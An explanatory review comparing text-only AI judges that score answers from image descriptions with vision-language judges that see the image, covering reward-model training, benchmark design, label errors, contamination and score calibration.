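# Text-only judges with image descriptions versus vision-language judges: does describing the image first still help?

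## Two ways to score an answer about an image

Vision-language models take in an image and text and write text in reply. People use them to read charts, caption photographs and answer questions about pictures. Developers who compare or train these models need scores for far more answers than people have time to read, so they often give the scoring to another model, the judge. They can do this in two ways. In describe-then-judge, one model (the describer) writes a description of the image, and a text-only judge, a language model that receives no image, scores the answers against that description. A native judge is a vision-language model that receives the image along with the answers.

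The difference is easiest to see in an example. A photograph shows a bench in a park, and the question is what the park is called. No name is visible. Answer A does not name the park, while answer B gives a name and adds that it is inscribed on the bench. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) report in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that human annotators preferred A.

A judge with neither image nor description has only the question and the two answers, so it would probably pick B. B answers the question and offers a supporting detail, while A does neither, and nothing in the wording shows that the inscription doesn't exist.

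A text-only judge can use a description to check B's answer only if the describer mentioned lettering. A note that the bench is bare, with no signs nearby, gives the judge grounds to reject B, but a description of just the trees, the path and the colour of the bench doesn't help it work out whether a name is visible. In a similar test, Zou and colleagues had a vision-language model caption the photo before judging. The caption left out whether a name was visible, and the judge accepted B's invented name. Their judge also had the image, so this wasn't strictly describe-then-judge, but a text-only judge with the same caption would have had even less information.

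The native judge had all the evidence it needed here but still picked B. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it replied that the name could not be determined from the image. When they gave it that reply as a reference for judging, it picked A. So a model can read an image correctly and still fail to use that reading when it compares two answers, and a sentence of text about the image can sometimes correct the failure. We can't tell from one pair of answers how often either happens. To find out, we need to define some terms and then look at benchmarks.

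### Scores, verdicts and pairs

A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to select outputs or to train another model. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) distinguishes two common kinds. One kind adds a small output layer to a base model to return a number. The other writes text containing a grade, a ranking or a choice between answers.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, built an early native reward model that returns a number. People compared two answers to a question about an image and marked the better one, giving priority to the answer with fewer claims that the image doesn't support. Training then pushed down this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

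L = −log σ( r(I, x, y₊) − r(I, x, y₋) )

Here I is the image, x the question, y₊ the preferred answer, y₋ the rejected one and r the model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same question about the same image.

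The same formula trains a text-only reward model if a written description replaces the image I. Whether a judge receives the image is therefore a separate choice from whether it returns a number, although published comparisons often vary both at once. More recent native reward models such as *BaseReward* (2025) and *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) also return a number.

Judges that write a verdict are easier to obtain, since any capable model can act as one with a suitable prompt. They can also explain their verdicts, which lets a developer see, for example, that the judge relied on an inscription that isn't in the image. However, their grades are somewhat noisy. In *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used model with image input, to grade captions out of 100. Its grades varied more than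 those of human experts. The researchers attributed this to sampling, since the model chooses partly by chance among likely next words, which may include 80, 82 and 85.

A judge can work pointwise, grading one answer at a time, or pairwise, comparing two answers. Pointwise judging scales better, but comparison seems to be the easier task. Ten answers to one question need ten grades but 45 comparisons, or 90 if the judge sees every pair in both orders. Zhang and colleagues used both orders because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. For 100 images, they paired a correct caption with one containing a subtle error, such as the wrong make of car. GPT-4V's choice matched the human choice in 95% of cases when it compared the captions directly, and in 86% when the researchers inferred its choice from separate grades. The sample is small, and choosing between a correct caption and a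 deliberately corrupted one is more clear-cut than choosing between two ordinary answers from different models.

Most of the evidence on judges is reported as pair accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge, comparing two answers to a question about an image, picks the one that humans preferred. Random guessing scores 50% on average.

A judge can often score above 50% without the image, because people tend to prefer answers that are fuller and better organised, and the judge can detect those qualities from the text alone. The blind baseline is the judge's pair accuracy when it receives the question and the answers but neither the image nor a description. Zou and colleagues subtract it from the judge's pair accuracy with the image and call the difference the image reliance score. For a text-only judge, the same subtraction shows how much the description contributed. Without a blind baseline,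 readers can't tell from pair accuracy whether the judge gained anything from the image.

### Why evaluators started with descriptions

Describe-then-judge began as a workaround, because in 2023 developers couldn't send images to the strongest language models. Liu, Li and colleagues introduced the vision-language model LLaVA in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (April 2023). They used a text-only version of GPT-4 as the judge and gave it text in place of each image. For photographs from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes, that text consisted of captions and a list of objects with the coordinates of a box around each. The judge received the question, this text and two answers, one from the model under test and one that GPT-4 had written from the same text. It graded both answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and the researchers reported the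 tested model's score relative to GPT-4's. For a harder set of 24 images, including memes, paintings and sketches, they wrote detailed descriptions by hand. The description of a photo of an open refrigerator, for example, includes the brand of the blueberry yogurt, which is the answer to one of the test questions.

Other groups also used text-only judges. Bitton, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *VisIT-Bench*, collected 592 test queries and paid crowdworkers to read each instruction and write a caption with the details needed to answer it. If the question was whether a wheelchair user could get into a shop, the caption described ramps and obstacles. GPT-4 then used the caption to choose between two answers. Sun and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 96 questions designed to provoke false claims about images. They said they used a text-only judge because the public interface to GPT-4 accepted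 only text. They gave the judge the names of the object categories in the image and a reference answer written by a human.

People supplied most of this text, so the early success of text-only judges is evidence about what a language model can do with a good human description. It is much weaker evidence about what a language model can do with a description written by another model, which makes mistakes of its own. Anyone scoring thousands of new images would have to use model-written descriptions.

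Native judges followed within months. Zhang and colleagues published their tests of GPT-4V in November 2023. Sun and colleagues had already given their reward model both the image and five human captions. They included the captions as a check on false claims, so combining the two sources is nearly as old as using either alone.

### How researchers built the benchmarks

Much of the evidence on how well judges agree with people comes from four benchmarks. They differ in who decided which answer was better and in which answer pairs were kept in the final version. Both differences can bias a comparison between vision-language and text-only judges.

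The earliest of them is *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which gathered 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 existing datasets covering captioning, mathematics, reading text in images, infographics and more. Six vision-language models wrote about 17,000 responses, which the researchers divided among three tasks: grading single responses from 1 to 5, choosing the better of two with ties allowed, and ranking a batch from best to worst. Six of the authors did the labelling, under instructions to ignore length, position and model names.

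Unlike the others, this benchmark includes a comparison between judging from an image and judging from a description in its original design. On a sample that included 425 answer pairs, the researchers also ran judges with no image and judges that received a detailed description from GPT-4V in place of the image. The labels are a weaker point because they came from a narrow panel of six authors of one paper. By Zou and colleagues' measure, the preferred answer was also the more informative one in about two thirds of the pairs. A judge that favors detail therefore starts with an advantage, whether or not it sees the image.

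Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) designed *VL-RewardBench* to be a harder benchmark. Of its 1,250 pairs, 749 test for hallucination (claims about things that aren't in the image), 318 test reasoning and 183 are general requests. The researchers took the hallucination and general pairs from five existing preference datasets and filtered them in steps.

1. Four small native judges (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B) judged every pair three times, with the order of the answers shuffled.
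2. The researchers took each model's majority verdict and kept only the pairs that all four models got wrong, which left 3,785.
3. Human checkers threw out pairs with wrong labels, poor images, or answers that differed only in style, and 932 remained.

The researchers built the reasoning pairs differently. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer questions from two existing tests, then paired answers whose word counts differed by less than 10%. GPT-4o drafted a label for each pair, and people checked the labels against the known correct answers.

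Filtering for pairs that judges got wrong is a reasonable way to find hard pairs, but the resulting set is a poor basis for comparing native and text-only judges. Suppose two judges each get 70% of a large pool right, and their mistakes are independent. If only the pairs that the first judge got wrong are kept, the first judge scores 0% and the second still scores about 70%, although neither is better than the other. The VL-RewardBench filter used four native judges and no text-only judges. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four, scored 19.1% on the hallucination pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Other native judges are also at a disadvantage to the extent that they make the same kinds of mistakes as those four.

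The size of the handicap for a bigger or newer native judge is hard to estimate. If the four small models failed because the wrong answer was longer or more confident, a text-only judge may well make the same mistake, and the filter then lowers both kinds of judges' scores. If they failed because they misread a small object, a good description could help the text-only judge on pairs selected to be hard for native judges. Either way, a text-only judge that beats a native one on these 932 pairs may not beat it on ordinary questions, and a native judge's accuracy on these pairs is not a reliable estimate of its accuracy in everyday use. The 318 reasoning pairs didn't go through this filter, though their draft labels came from GPT-4o, one of the judges under test. Hallucination pairs make up 60% of the total and so heavily influence overall accuracy. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging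 the three categories with equal weight, but papers don't always report the same average.

A second side effect of the filter is that a pair every judge gets "wrong" is more likely than most to be mislabeled. This is presumably one reason the human checkers removed three quarters of the pairs that passed it. Zou and colleagues still found many errors in VL-RewardBench, as well as in MLLM-as-a-Judge. In one pair, the preferred answer reports a single trail in snow that plainly has several. They corrected the errors by hand before running their own tests, so their figures don't exactly match those in the original papers.

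Yasunaga and colleagues spent more on labels for Multimodal RewardBench, which has 5,211 triplets, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The triplets cover six areas: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. Experts paid $250 an hour labelled the long answers in the first three areas and in mathematics. Three annotators judged each pair for the general prompts, and the researchers dropped cases without a clear majority. For knowledge and mathematics, they drew ten answers from one model and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, so that differences in style between models would not reveal which was correct. Experts then discarded about 40% of those pairs because the correct answer relied on faulty reasoning. The labels for the remaining areas came from existing answer keys.

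Multimodal RewardBench did not require a judge to fail on a pair before including it, so it allows a fairer comparison of judges with and without access to the image. However, some parts of the benchmark depend on the image much more than others. In 508 of the safety pairs, the prompt asks something like whether the person in a photo is rich or poor, and the chosen response is always "unclear", so a judge that can't see the image could get every one right. In the 1,200 short visual questions, the image matters much more. When one answer gives the correct count and the other an incorrect one, the wording gives a judge almost no help in choosing between them, and a description helps only if the describer counted the same objects. The overall score mixes these cases, so the breakdown by area is more useful for judging whether descriptions help.

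*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), the newest of the four, has four tasks with 1,000 expert-annotated pairs each, and three of them concern images that a model has generated or edited. Only the fourth, reasoning about images, bears on scoring answers to questions, and both answers are plain text in just 350 of its 1,000 pairs. In the rest, at least one answer contains an image, so a text-only judge would also need descriptions of the images in the answers.

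There are now three views. The first is that native judges are enough, because they have the image, any description leaves something out, and the limitation that forced evaluators to use captions in 2023 is gone. The second is that text-only judges with descriptions are still worth using, because a strong language model may weigh the evidence better than a vision-language model does, and because people can read and correct a written description. The third is that a native judge should get both the image and a text about it, because the judge in the park-bench case had the image from the start but picked the right answer only when it also had a sentence saying that no name was there.

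## The case that native judges are enough

A native judge can read an answer first and then check the image for what the answer claims, such as the inscription in the park-bench case. A describer usually writes before it has seen the answers, so it has to guess which details will matter.

Using two models also allows errors at two points. Suppose a describer records the deciding detail correctly for 85% of images, and a text-only judge picks the right answer 90% of the time when it has that detail and half the time when it doesn't. Together they get 84% right (0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.50). Even a perfect text-only judge would reach only 92.5%, because it would still be guessing on the other 15% of images, so a stronger judge can't fully make up for a weak describer. Native judges misread images too, so this example doesn't prove that they do better.

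The last part of the argument is that native judges are easier to train. A native judge is one model, so when it picks the wrong answer, a single correction can adjust both how it handles the image and how it weighs the answers. In describe-then-judge, the usual training methods can't pass a correction from the judge back to the describer, because the two are connected only by ordinary text. Developers have to train the describer separately or use reinforcement learning.

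### How developers build a native reward model

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a typical design in *Skywork-VL Reward*. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and replaced its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that returns a score. The finished model scores one answer at a time.

1. A vision encoder splits the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
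2. A small adapter converts these lists into visual tokens, which the language model can process alongside words.
3. The language model processes the visual tokens, the question and the answer. At each position it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that can reflect everything up to that point.
4. The new layer, called a scalar head, takes the hidden state after the last word of the answer, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is the score.

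The researchers trained the model with the pairwise loss introduced earlier, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. That model converts a difference in scores into a probability that people prefer one answer to the other:

P(y₊ preferred to y₋) = σ( r₊ − r₋ )

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose the head first scores the park-bench answers at 0.4 for A, which people preferred, and 1.1 for B. The difference is −0.7, so the model gives A a 33% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 1.10. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. The gradient for each score has a size of 0.67, which is one minus the probability. If the scores later reach 1.5 for A and −0.3 for B, the probability is 86%, the loss is 0.15 and the gradient size is 0.14. Training therefore adjusts the scores most on pairs that the model still gets wrong.

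Wang and colleagues used about 190,000 comparisons, 70% of them with images. One large source consists of GPT-4o's judgments rather than human preferences, and GPT-4o also rewrote some of the preferred answers. For just over half of the in-house data on mathematics and science, one model described the image and a text-only reasoning model wrote an answer from the description.

The "end to end" training also left out the vision encoder, which Wang and colleagues froze. Preference training changed only the adapter, the language model and the head. Even so, accuracy on the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench rose from 42% for the original Qwen model to 80%. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the language model learned to use visual information it had previously underused or learned what wording tends to accompany false claims.

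There is some evidence that vision-language models already encode visual information that a judge can use. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, froze a vision-language model and trained only a scalar head. They took captions from the web and made a worse version of each, often by changing one detail, such as the colour of a fence. The head learned to score the original higher. In one test with a 2-billion-parameter model, a head with 2,048 weights picked the original caption in 82% of new pairs that differed in a single detail. Swapping one colour for another leaves few clues in the wording, so the frozen model's hidden states probably already encoded whether the caption fit the image. The best results came from hidden states well below the model's top layer.

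The same experiments show that a judge's score can be poor evidence of how well the model reads images. On the Multimodal RewardBench pairs where the right answer is always "unclear", the head on the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% and the head on an 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. The researchers traced the difference to answer length, because the smaller model's head tended to favour short answers and the larger model's head long ones.

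In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to make the score easier to inspect. Their model, VL-MDR, uses the image and question to pick three relevant criteria from a list of 21, such as object counting or geometry. It then scores the answer on each criterion and takes a weighted average. If counting has a weight of 0.5 and a score of 0.9, and the other two criteria have weights of 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the overall score is 0.71. A developer can see that the answer did well on counting and worse on the other two criteria, but not which object it got wrong.

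### Judges that reason before giving a verdict

A scalar head produces its score without writing out any reasoning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (*R1-Reward*, 2025) trained a judge that writes an analysis of both answers and then outputs the number of the better one. They used the same Qwen model as Skywork-VL Reward, with 200,000 labelled pairs.

Training had two stages. First, GPT-4o wrote an analysis of each pair, with up to three attempts to reach the labelled verdict, and the model learned to imitate these analyses. The second stage used reinforcement learning on the harder pairs, where GPT-4o had needed more than one attempt or had never reached the right verdict. The model wrote its own analyses, and training made the ones that received high rewards more likely. This stage required no example analyses, because a program could check the verdict against the label.

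The reward for each attempt was:

reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each term on the right is 1 if the attempt passes that check and 0 if it fails. A correct verdict that follows from the analysis, in the right format, scores 2. A correct verdict that contradicts the analysis scores 1.5, and a wrong verdict scores at most 0.5. Zhang and colleagues added the consistency check because the model sometimes wrote an analysis supporting the second answer and then chose the first. When the first answer was labelled as better, a reward based only on the verdict reinforced this inconsistency. A second vision-language model checks whether the analysis and the verdict agree.

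The researchers also had to stop training from collapsing. Standard methods subtract the batch average from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. If 255 of 256 attempts earn 1 and one earns 0, that one gets a value of about −16 and can dominate the update. They ignored any value more than three standard deviations from the average.

In one example from the paper, the judge makes a calculation error, goes back to the bar chart and corrects itself. A text-only judge could recheck its arithmetic, but it couldn't check the chart if the describer had misread a bar. Being able to recheck the image is perhaps the clearest advantage of having it available throughout.

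R1-Reward also improves when it judges each pair more than once. Its average across the three VL-RewardBench categories rose from 71.4% with one analysis per pair to 76.4% with the majority verdict of 15. The researchers also report that at least one of the 15 verdicts was right for nearly every pair. They take this as a sign of untapped ability, but 15 random guesses between two options would almost always include the right answer too.

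Majority voting doesn't help every judge. The VL-RewardBench paper by Li and colleagues reports that GPT-4o's average rose from 60.3% with one verdict to 62.7% with seven, while Qwen2-VL-72B lost 1.7 points with five verdicts instead of one. Voting makes a judge more consistent, which lowers its accuracy on pairs it usually gets wrong, and VL-RewardBench has many such pairs for weaker models.

### Judging skill learned from text

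Developers have far more preference data for text than for images, which is one reason to keep a text-only judge. A language model can learn from this data what makes one argument sounder or one explanation clearer than another. If a native judge can learn the same things from text, a separate text-only judge is less necessary.

Several groups have used text to train native judges. *Flex-Judge* (2025) trained a multimodal judge on roughly 1,000 text-only examples, and *MR. Judge* (2025) also carried reasoning learned from text into a native judge. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale. It first trained a vision-language model with reinforcement learning on 400,000 text-only preference pairs, keeping the vision encoder frozen. It then trained the model on 20,000 pairs in which a GPT-5 caption replaced each image or video, and taught it to reproduce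 its caption-based analyses when given the image itself. Finally, it applied reinforcement learning on another 20,000 pairs with the original images and videos.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average across the three VL-RewardBench categories was 75.9%. The same base model trained only on the multimodal preference data scored 66.6%. Without the first stage, the score was 68.8%, so most of the improvement depended on that stage. It also included some supervised training on written explanations, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the 400,000 pairs.

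The improvement was uneven. Accuracy rose by 18 points on general requests, from 57.2% to 75.4%, and by 6 points on reasoning. It rose by less than 4 points on the hallucination pairs, where the judge most needs to check claims against the image. This is about what one would expect if training on text improves how a judge weighs answers but does little to improve how well it perceives images.

Native reward models have also become good judges of plain text. On RewardBench, a text-only benchmark, Skywork-VL Reward scored 90.1%, while the best language-only reward models of similar size that its developers tested scored 93.1%. A developer who replaces a small text-only judge with a native one therefore loses about three points on text but no longer needs image descriptions.

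This approach still uses descriptions, though. In one stage of training, the MSRL judge was a text-only judge that read captions, and the final version writes its own caption before it analyses the answers. Leaving out the caption-based reinforcement learning lowered the score by 1.6 points, and leaving out the step that transferred caption-based analyses to images lowered it by 2.5. MSRL supports using a single model that describes the image before judging the answers.

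### Benchmark scores since 2024

In the original VL-RewardBench tests, GPT-4o scored 65.8% overall (65.4% in the paper's abstract) and 62.4% on the macro average, which weights the three categories equally. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly higher on both, and most small open models did worse than chance.

The two averages can rank judges differently. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* had the same overall accuracy as GPT-4o in early 2025, but its macro average was almost eight points higher. It did very well on general requests, which make up 15% of the pairs but count for a third of the macro average. The table compares later judges, in percent. Wang and colleagues, who tested GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Pro for *MSRL*, report only macro averages.

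| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward, 7B (2025) | 84.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| Skywork-VL Reward, 7B (2025) | 66.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 73.1 | 69.0 |
| R1-Reward, 7B (2025) | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.2 | 76.5 | 76.0 | – | 70.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.6 | 78.9 | 86.7 | – | 73.4 |
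| MSRL, 8B (2026) | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | – | 75.9 |
| VL-MDR, 7B (2026) | 71.3 | 75.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| Frozen model with scalar head, 32B (2026) | 47.5 | 81.0 | 66.3 | 72.4 | 64.9 |

Small trained judges now clearly outperform GPT-4o, and the best of them beats Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable general model, on the macro average. Gemini 3 Pro is much better on reasoning but does worse on general requests, where the right answer depends more on taste, which models trained on preference data have had a chance to learn. Gemini 3 Pro is about a year old, so newer frontier models may well score higher.

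Differences of a point or two between the 7B models mean little, because the test setup evidently affects scores a lot. Skywork-VL Reward, R1-Reward and VL-MDR all build on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, but the Skywork paper reports 48.0% overall for that model before training and the VL-MDR paper reports 31.9%. R1-Reward's reported overall score of 71.9% is also puzzling, because weighting its category scores by the number of pairs in each gives about 77%. The same calculation reproduces the published figures for Skywork-VL Reward and VL-MDR almost exactly, and gives about 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and the MSRL judge.

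A more serious problem is that some judges may have been trained on the test pairs. R1-Reward and VL-MDR were each trained on data from four of the five datasets that supplied VL-RewardBench's general and hallucination pairs, and Skywork-VL Reward was trained on data from one, RLAIF-V. Li and colleagues, who built the frozen model, found that 326 of the benchmark's 1,247 available pairs overlap with RLAIF-V. Models they fine-tuned on RLAIF-V got 80% of the overlapping pairs right, compared with 60–64% for models not trained on it. On the remaining pairs, the fine-tuned models did no better than the others.

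An advantage of 16 to 20 points on a quarter of the benchmark adds four or five points to the overall score. If Skywork-VL Reward and VL-MDR benefited to the same extent, their true overall accuracy would be around 68–69%, still better than GPT-4o's but a much smaller advance than the table shows. Overlap with the other source datasets could lower that accuracy further.

Native judges score higher on pairs not selected for difficulty. When Li and colleagues drew random pairs with the same mix of tasks as VL-RewardBench, Gemini models scored above 95%. On Multimodal RewardBench, Wang and colleagues report an average of 91.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 74.9% for GPT-4o. These results are probably a better guide to everyday scoring than those on VL-RewardBench's hard cases.

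Multimodal RewardBench 2 shows a similar rise among frontier models. On average over its four tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.9% and GPT-5 72.2%. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 74% and 80%, depending on the task. Hu and colleagues put the human level above 90%, which is high partly because they kept only pairs on which people largely agreed.

On the 350 reasoning pairs with two plain-text answers, which are the most relevant here, GPT-4o scored about 56%, GPT-5 79% and Gemini 3 Pro 80%. In the rest of the reasoning task, judges strongly tended to prefer an answer that contained an image, so those results are weak evidence of how they score text. Even the 80% score is clearly below human judgment on hard visual problems, but it doesn't show whether a text-only judge with a good description would close any of that gap.

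### Native judges rank better than they score

Some uses need more than a correct ranking. For example, a developer who keeps only answers graded 4 or higher needs a 4 to mean roughly the same thing for a chart as for a holiday photo.

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three native judges: LLaVA-Critic-7B, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges graded 5,717 answers from MLLM-as-a-Judge on its scale of 1 to 5. They matched the human annotator's exact grade only 32–34% of the time and were off by two or more points 24–30% of the time. They often gave close to a 3 to answers that the annotator had given a 1, and they marked the best answers down. A threshold of 3 would therefore let through many of the worst answers, even if the judge had ranked them below the good ones.

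The researchers also measured how precisely a judge's grade for a single answer predicts the human grade. They used half of the data to learn how human grades varied with the probabilities that a judge assigned to each of the five grades. For every answer in the other half, they calculated a range meant to contain the human grade 90% of the time. These ranges averaged about three points wide, out of a possible four. For LLaVA-Critic, the widths ran from 2.1 points for questions about aesthetics to 3.5 for infographics.

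Some of this uncertainty comes from the human grades. Only one person graded each answer, and another might have graded it differently. On a captioning benchmark that combined grades from several people, the same method produced ranges 4.5 times narrower. Captioning is also a more uniform task, so it isn't clear how much of the narrowing came from more reliable human grades. Even the ranking was far from perfect on MLLM-as-a-Judge, where the judges' grades correlated with the human grades at only 0.30 to 0.46.

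Scores from a scalar head are also comparable only between answers to the same question about the same image. Grading answers separately can still be a good way to rank them. Li and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-Critic on VL-RewardBench, one trained to grade single answers and one trained to compare pairs. The single-answer version was right 52.9% of the time and the pairwise version 47.4%, although the pairwise version did better on reasoning. Developers can also have a judge rank more than two answers at once. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) presents a reward model that scores several answers in a single pass, and a test set of 240 prompts, each with eight answers that people ranked from best to worst.

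The ranking result is a good reason to be careful with a native judge's individual grades, but it isn't evidence for describe-then-judge, because Kumar and colleagues tested only native judges. A text-only judge that grades from a description may be just as unreliable.

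## The case for keeping text-only judges with descriptions

The native judge in the park-bench case made its mistake when weighing the answers, so seeing the bench more clearly wouldn't have helped. The case for text-only judges depends on such mistakes being common. If they are, it may be better to give a written description to a strong text-only judge than the image to a judge that reasons less well.

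The strongest language models can now take images, so the case for judging from descriptions requires either that a model trained only on text judges better than a vision-language model of similar size, or that a vision-language model judges better from a description than from the image.

A text-only judge might also be worth using even if it is slightly less accurate than a vision-language judge, because people can check and reuse the image descriptions.

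### Whether language models judge better

*BaseReward* compares the two kinds of model fairly cleanly. Its developers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven preference datasets and another on only the four without images. The extra image data did not improve results on two text-only benchmarks. Two language models of similar size, trained on the same four text datasets, both beat the vision-language model. The developers concluded that a separate reward model should score plain text.

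Some of that gap may be specific to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. InternVL3-8B, another vision-language model, averaged 81.1% on the text benchmarks after training on all seven datasets, compared with 74.8% for the Qwen model.

The developers also averaged the scores of these two native reward models and then added a language model to the group. The text average rose from 80.7% to 82.7%, but the results on all three multimodal benchmarks did not change, so the language model probably took no part in scoring the pairs with images. That would fit the developers' advice to choose the reward model according to whether the input contains an image.

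So the language models won on tests where the text contained all the evidence. On a question about an image, the describer may leave some of it out, and a rough calculation shows how much that matters. Take the RewardBench scores from the previous section, about 93% for the best small language-only reward model and 90% for a native one. Suppose each judge is that accurate when it has the deciding detail and guesses when it doesn't. If the describer records the detail for a share d of images and the native judge picks it up for a share n, their accuracies are:

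text-only: 0.50 + 0.43d  native: 0.50 + 0.40n

The text-only judge is ahead only if d is more than 93% of n. A three-point advantage in judging therefore makes up for a describer that misses about 7% of the details a native judge would catch, but not for one that misses 20%.

### The MLLM-as-a-Judge description experiment

MLLM-as-a-Judge provides the best-known evidence for the second claim, that a model can judge better from a description. The table shows Chen and colleagues' results for GPT-4V and three text-only models. The scores with the image come from the full benchmark, and the others come from a smaller sample. The scoring column gives the correlation between the judge's grades and human grades. The ranking column gives the distance between the judge's order and the human order, so lower is better.

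| Judge | Evidence | Scoring | Pairs, ties allowed | Pairs, no ties | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Image (full set) | 0.490 | 0.636 | 0.773 | 0.361 |
| GPT-4V | Description | 0.435 | 0.544 | 0.878 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4V | Neither | 0.299 | 0.491 | 0.868 | 0.394 |
| GPT-3.5 | Description | 0.154 | 0.453 | 0.591 | 0.473 |
| GPT-3.5 | Neither | 0.223 | 0.459 | 0.644 | 0.504 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Description | 0.054 | 0.374 | 0.543 | 0.603 |
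| Mixtral-8x7B | Neither | 0.151 | 0.478 | 0.731 | 0.546 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Description | 0.060 | 0.404 | 0.550 | 0.643 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Neither | 0.126 | 0.374 | 0.537 | 0.583 |

Chen and colleagues point out that on pairs without ties, judging from a description beat judging from the image, by 0.878 to 0.773. But GPT-4V scored 0.868 with no information about the image. The smaller sample was probably easier, since hiding the image is unlikely to improve GPT-4V's accuracy by almost ten points.

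Several things suggest the samples aren't comparable. The paper describes the smaller sample as 10% of the data, but it has 425 of the 8,256 pairs, or about 5%. The mix of tasks may also differ. Chen and colleagues added four of their 14 datasets late in the project, and on the other ten GPT-4V with the image scores 0.806. If the sample came only from those ten, about a third of the apparent advantage disappears. The model versions may not match either, since the paper lists GPT-4 among the models tested without images when it describes the setup, but labels the results GPT-4V.

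Comparing the description with the blind baseline is fairer, because both used the same sample. But GPT-4V judged all 425 pairs with a description and only 355 without one. The researchers skipped a pair if the judge repeatedly refused or broke the required format. If GPT-4V tended to refuse when it couldn't tell which answer was right, the blind baseline's 0.868 is too high and the description helped by more than one point.

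The no-tie scores also cover fewer than the full 425 pairs. If every pair has equal weight in the averages, GPT-4V with a description was right on about 231 pairs (54.4%) when ties were allowed. Those 231 include all its correct verdicts on the no-tie pairs, so its 87.8% accuracy on no-tie pairs implies that there were at most about 263 of them. By the same reasoning, the blind score covers at most about 200 pairs. A one-point difference is then two or three pairs, which is well within chance.

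The scoring result is better evidence for descriptions. GPT-4V's correlation with human grades rose from 0.299 to 0.435 when it was given the description, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large with about 600 answers in each condition. The correlation was higher still with the image, at 0.490 on the full set. The image also did better on ranking and on pairs with ties allowed, so the description beat the image on only one of the four measures, pairs without ties.

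The paper's text is inconsistent with its table on the text-only models. According to the text, language models judge much better with descriptions, but the correlation cited, 0.435, is GPT-4V's in the table. In the table, a description lowered the scoring correlation of all three text-only models, and Mixtral's accuracy on pairs without ties fell from 0.731 to 0.543, barely above guessing. The text also credits these three models with writing the descriptions, but according to the paper's explanation of the setup, GPT-4V wrote them.

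The labels for the two conditions may have been swapped for these models, which would make most of the numbers match the prose. Long descriptions may also have distracted models of that generation. Without knowing which explanation is right, we can't use these rows as evidence for either side.

A description helped GPT-4V grade single answers, but there is no reliable sign that it worked better than the image. The experiment didn't test whether a stronger text model would beat a vision-language judge, because GPT-4V was the judge in both conditions. Its most lasting contribution may be the blind baseline, which Zou and colleagues later made the basis of their image reliance score.

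### Judging screenshots from text

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, compared the two methods on a different problem, judging whether a software agent had completed a task on a website or phone, such as finding the cost of the user's latest cancelled order. Each judge received the instruction, the agent's actions and the final screen. GPT-4V saw the screenshot directly. In the two-step version, a small vision-language model described the screenshot and a language model gave the verdict.

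The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-VL-chat on 1,263 screenshots with descriptions and used it as the describer. They also gave it the output of a program that extracts text from images. The table shows how often each judge agreed with WebArena's handwritten tests or, in the Android experiment, with people.

| Judge | WebArena | Android |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V with screenshot | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen-VL-chat with screenshot | 68.0% | 70.2% |
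| Describer + Mixtral | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| Describer + GPT-4 | 82.1% | 89.8% |

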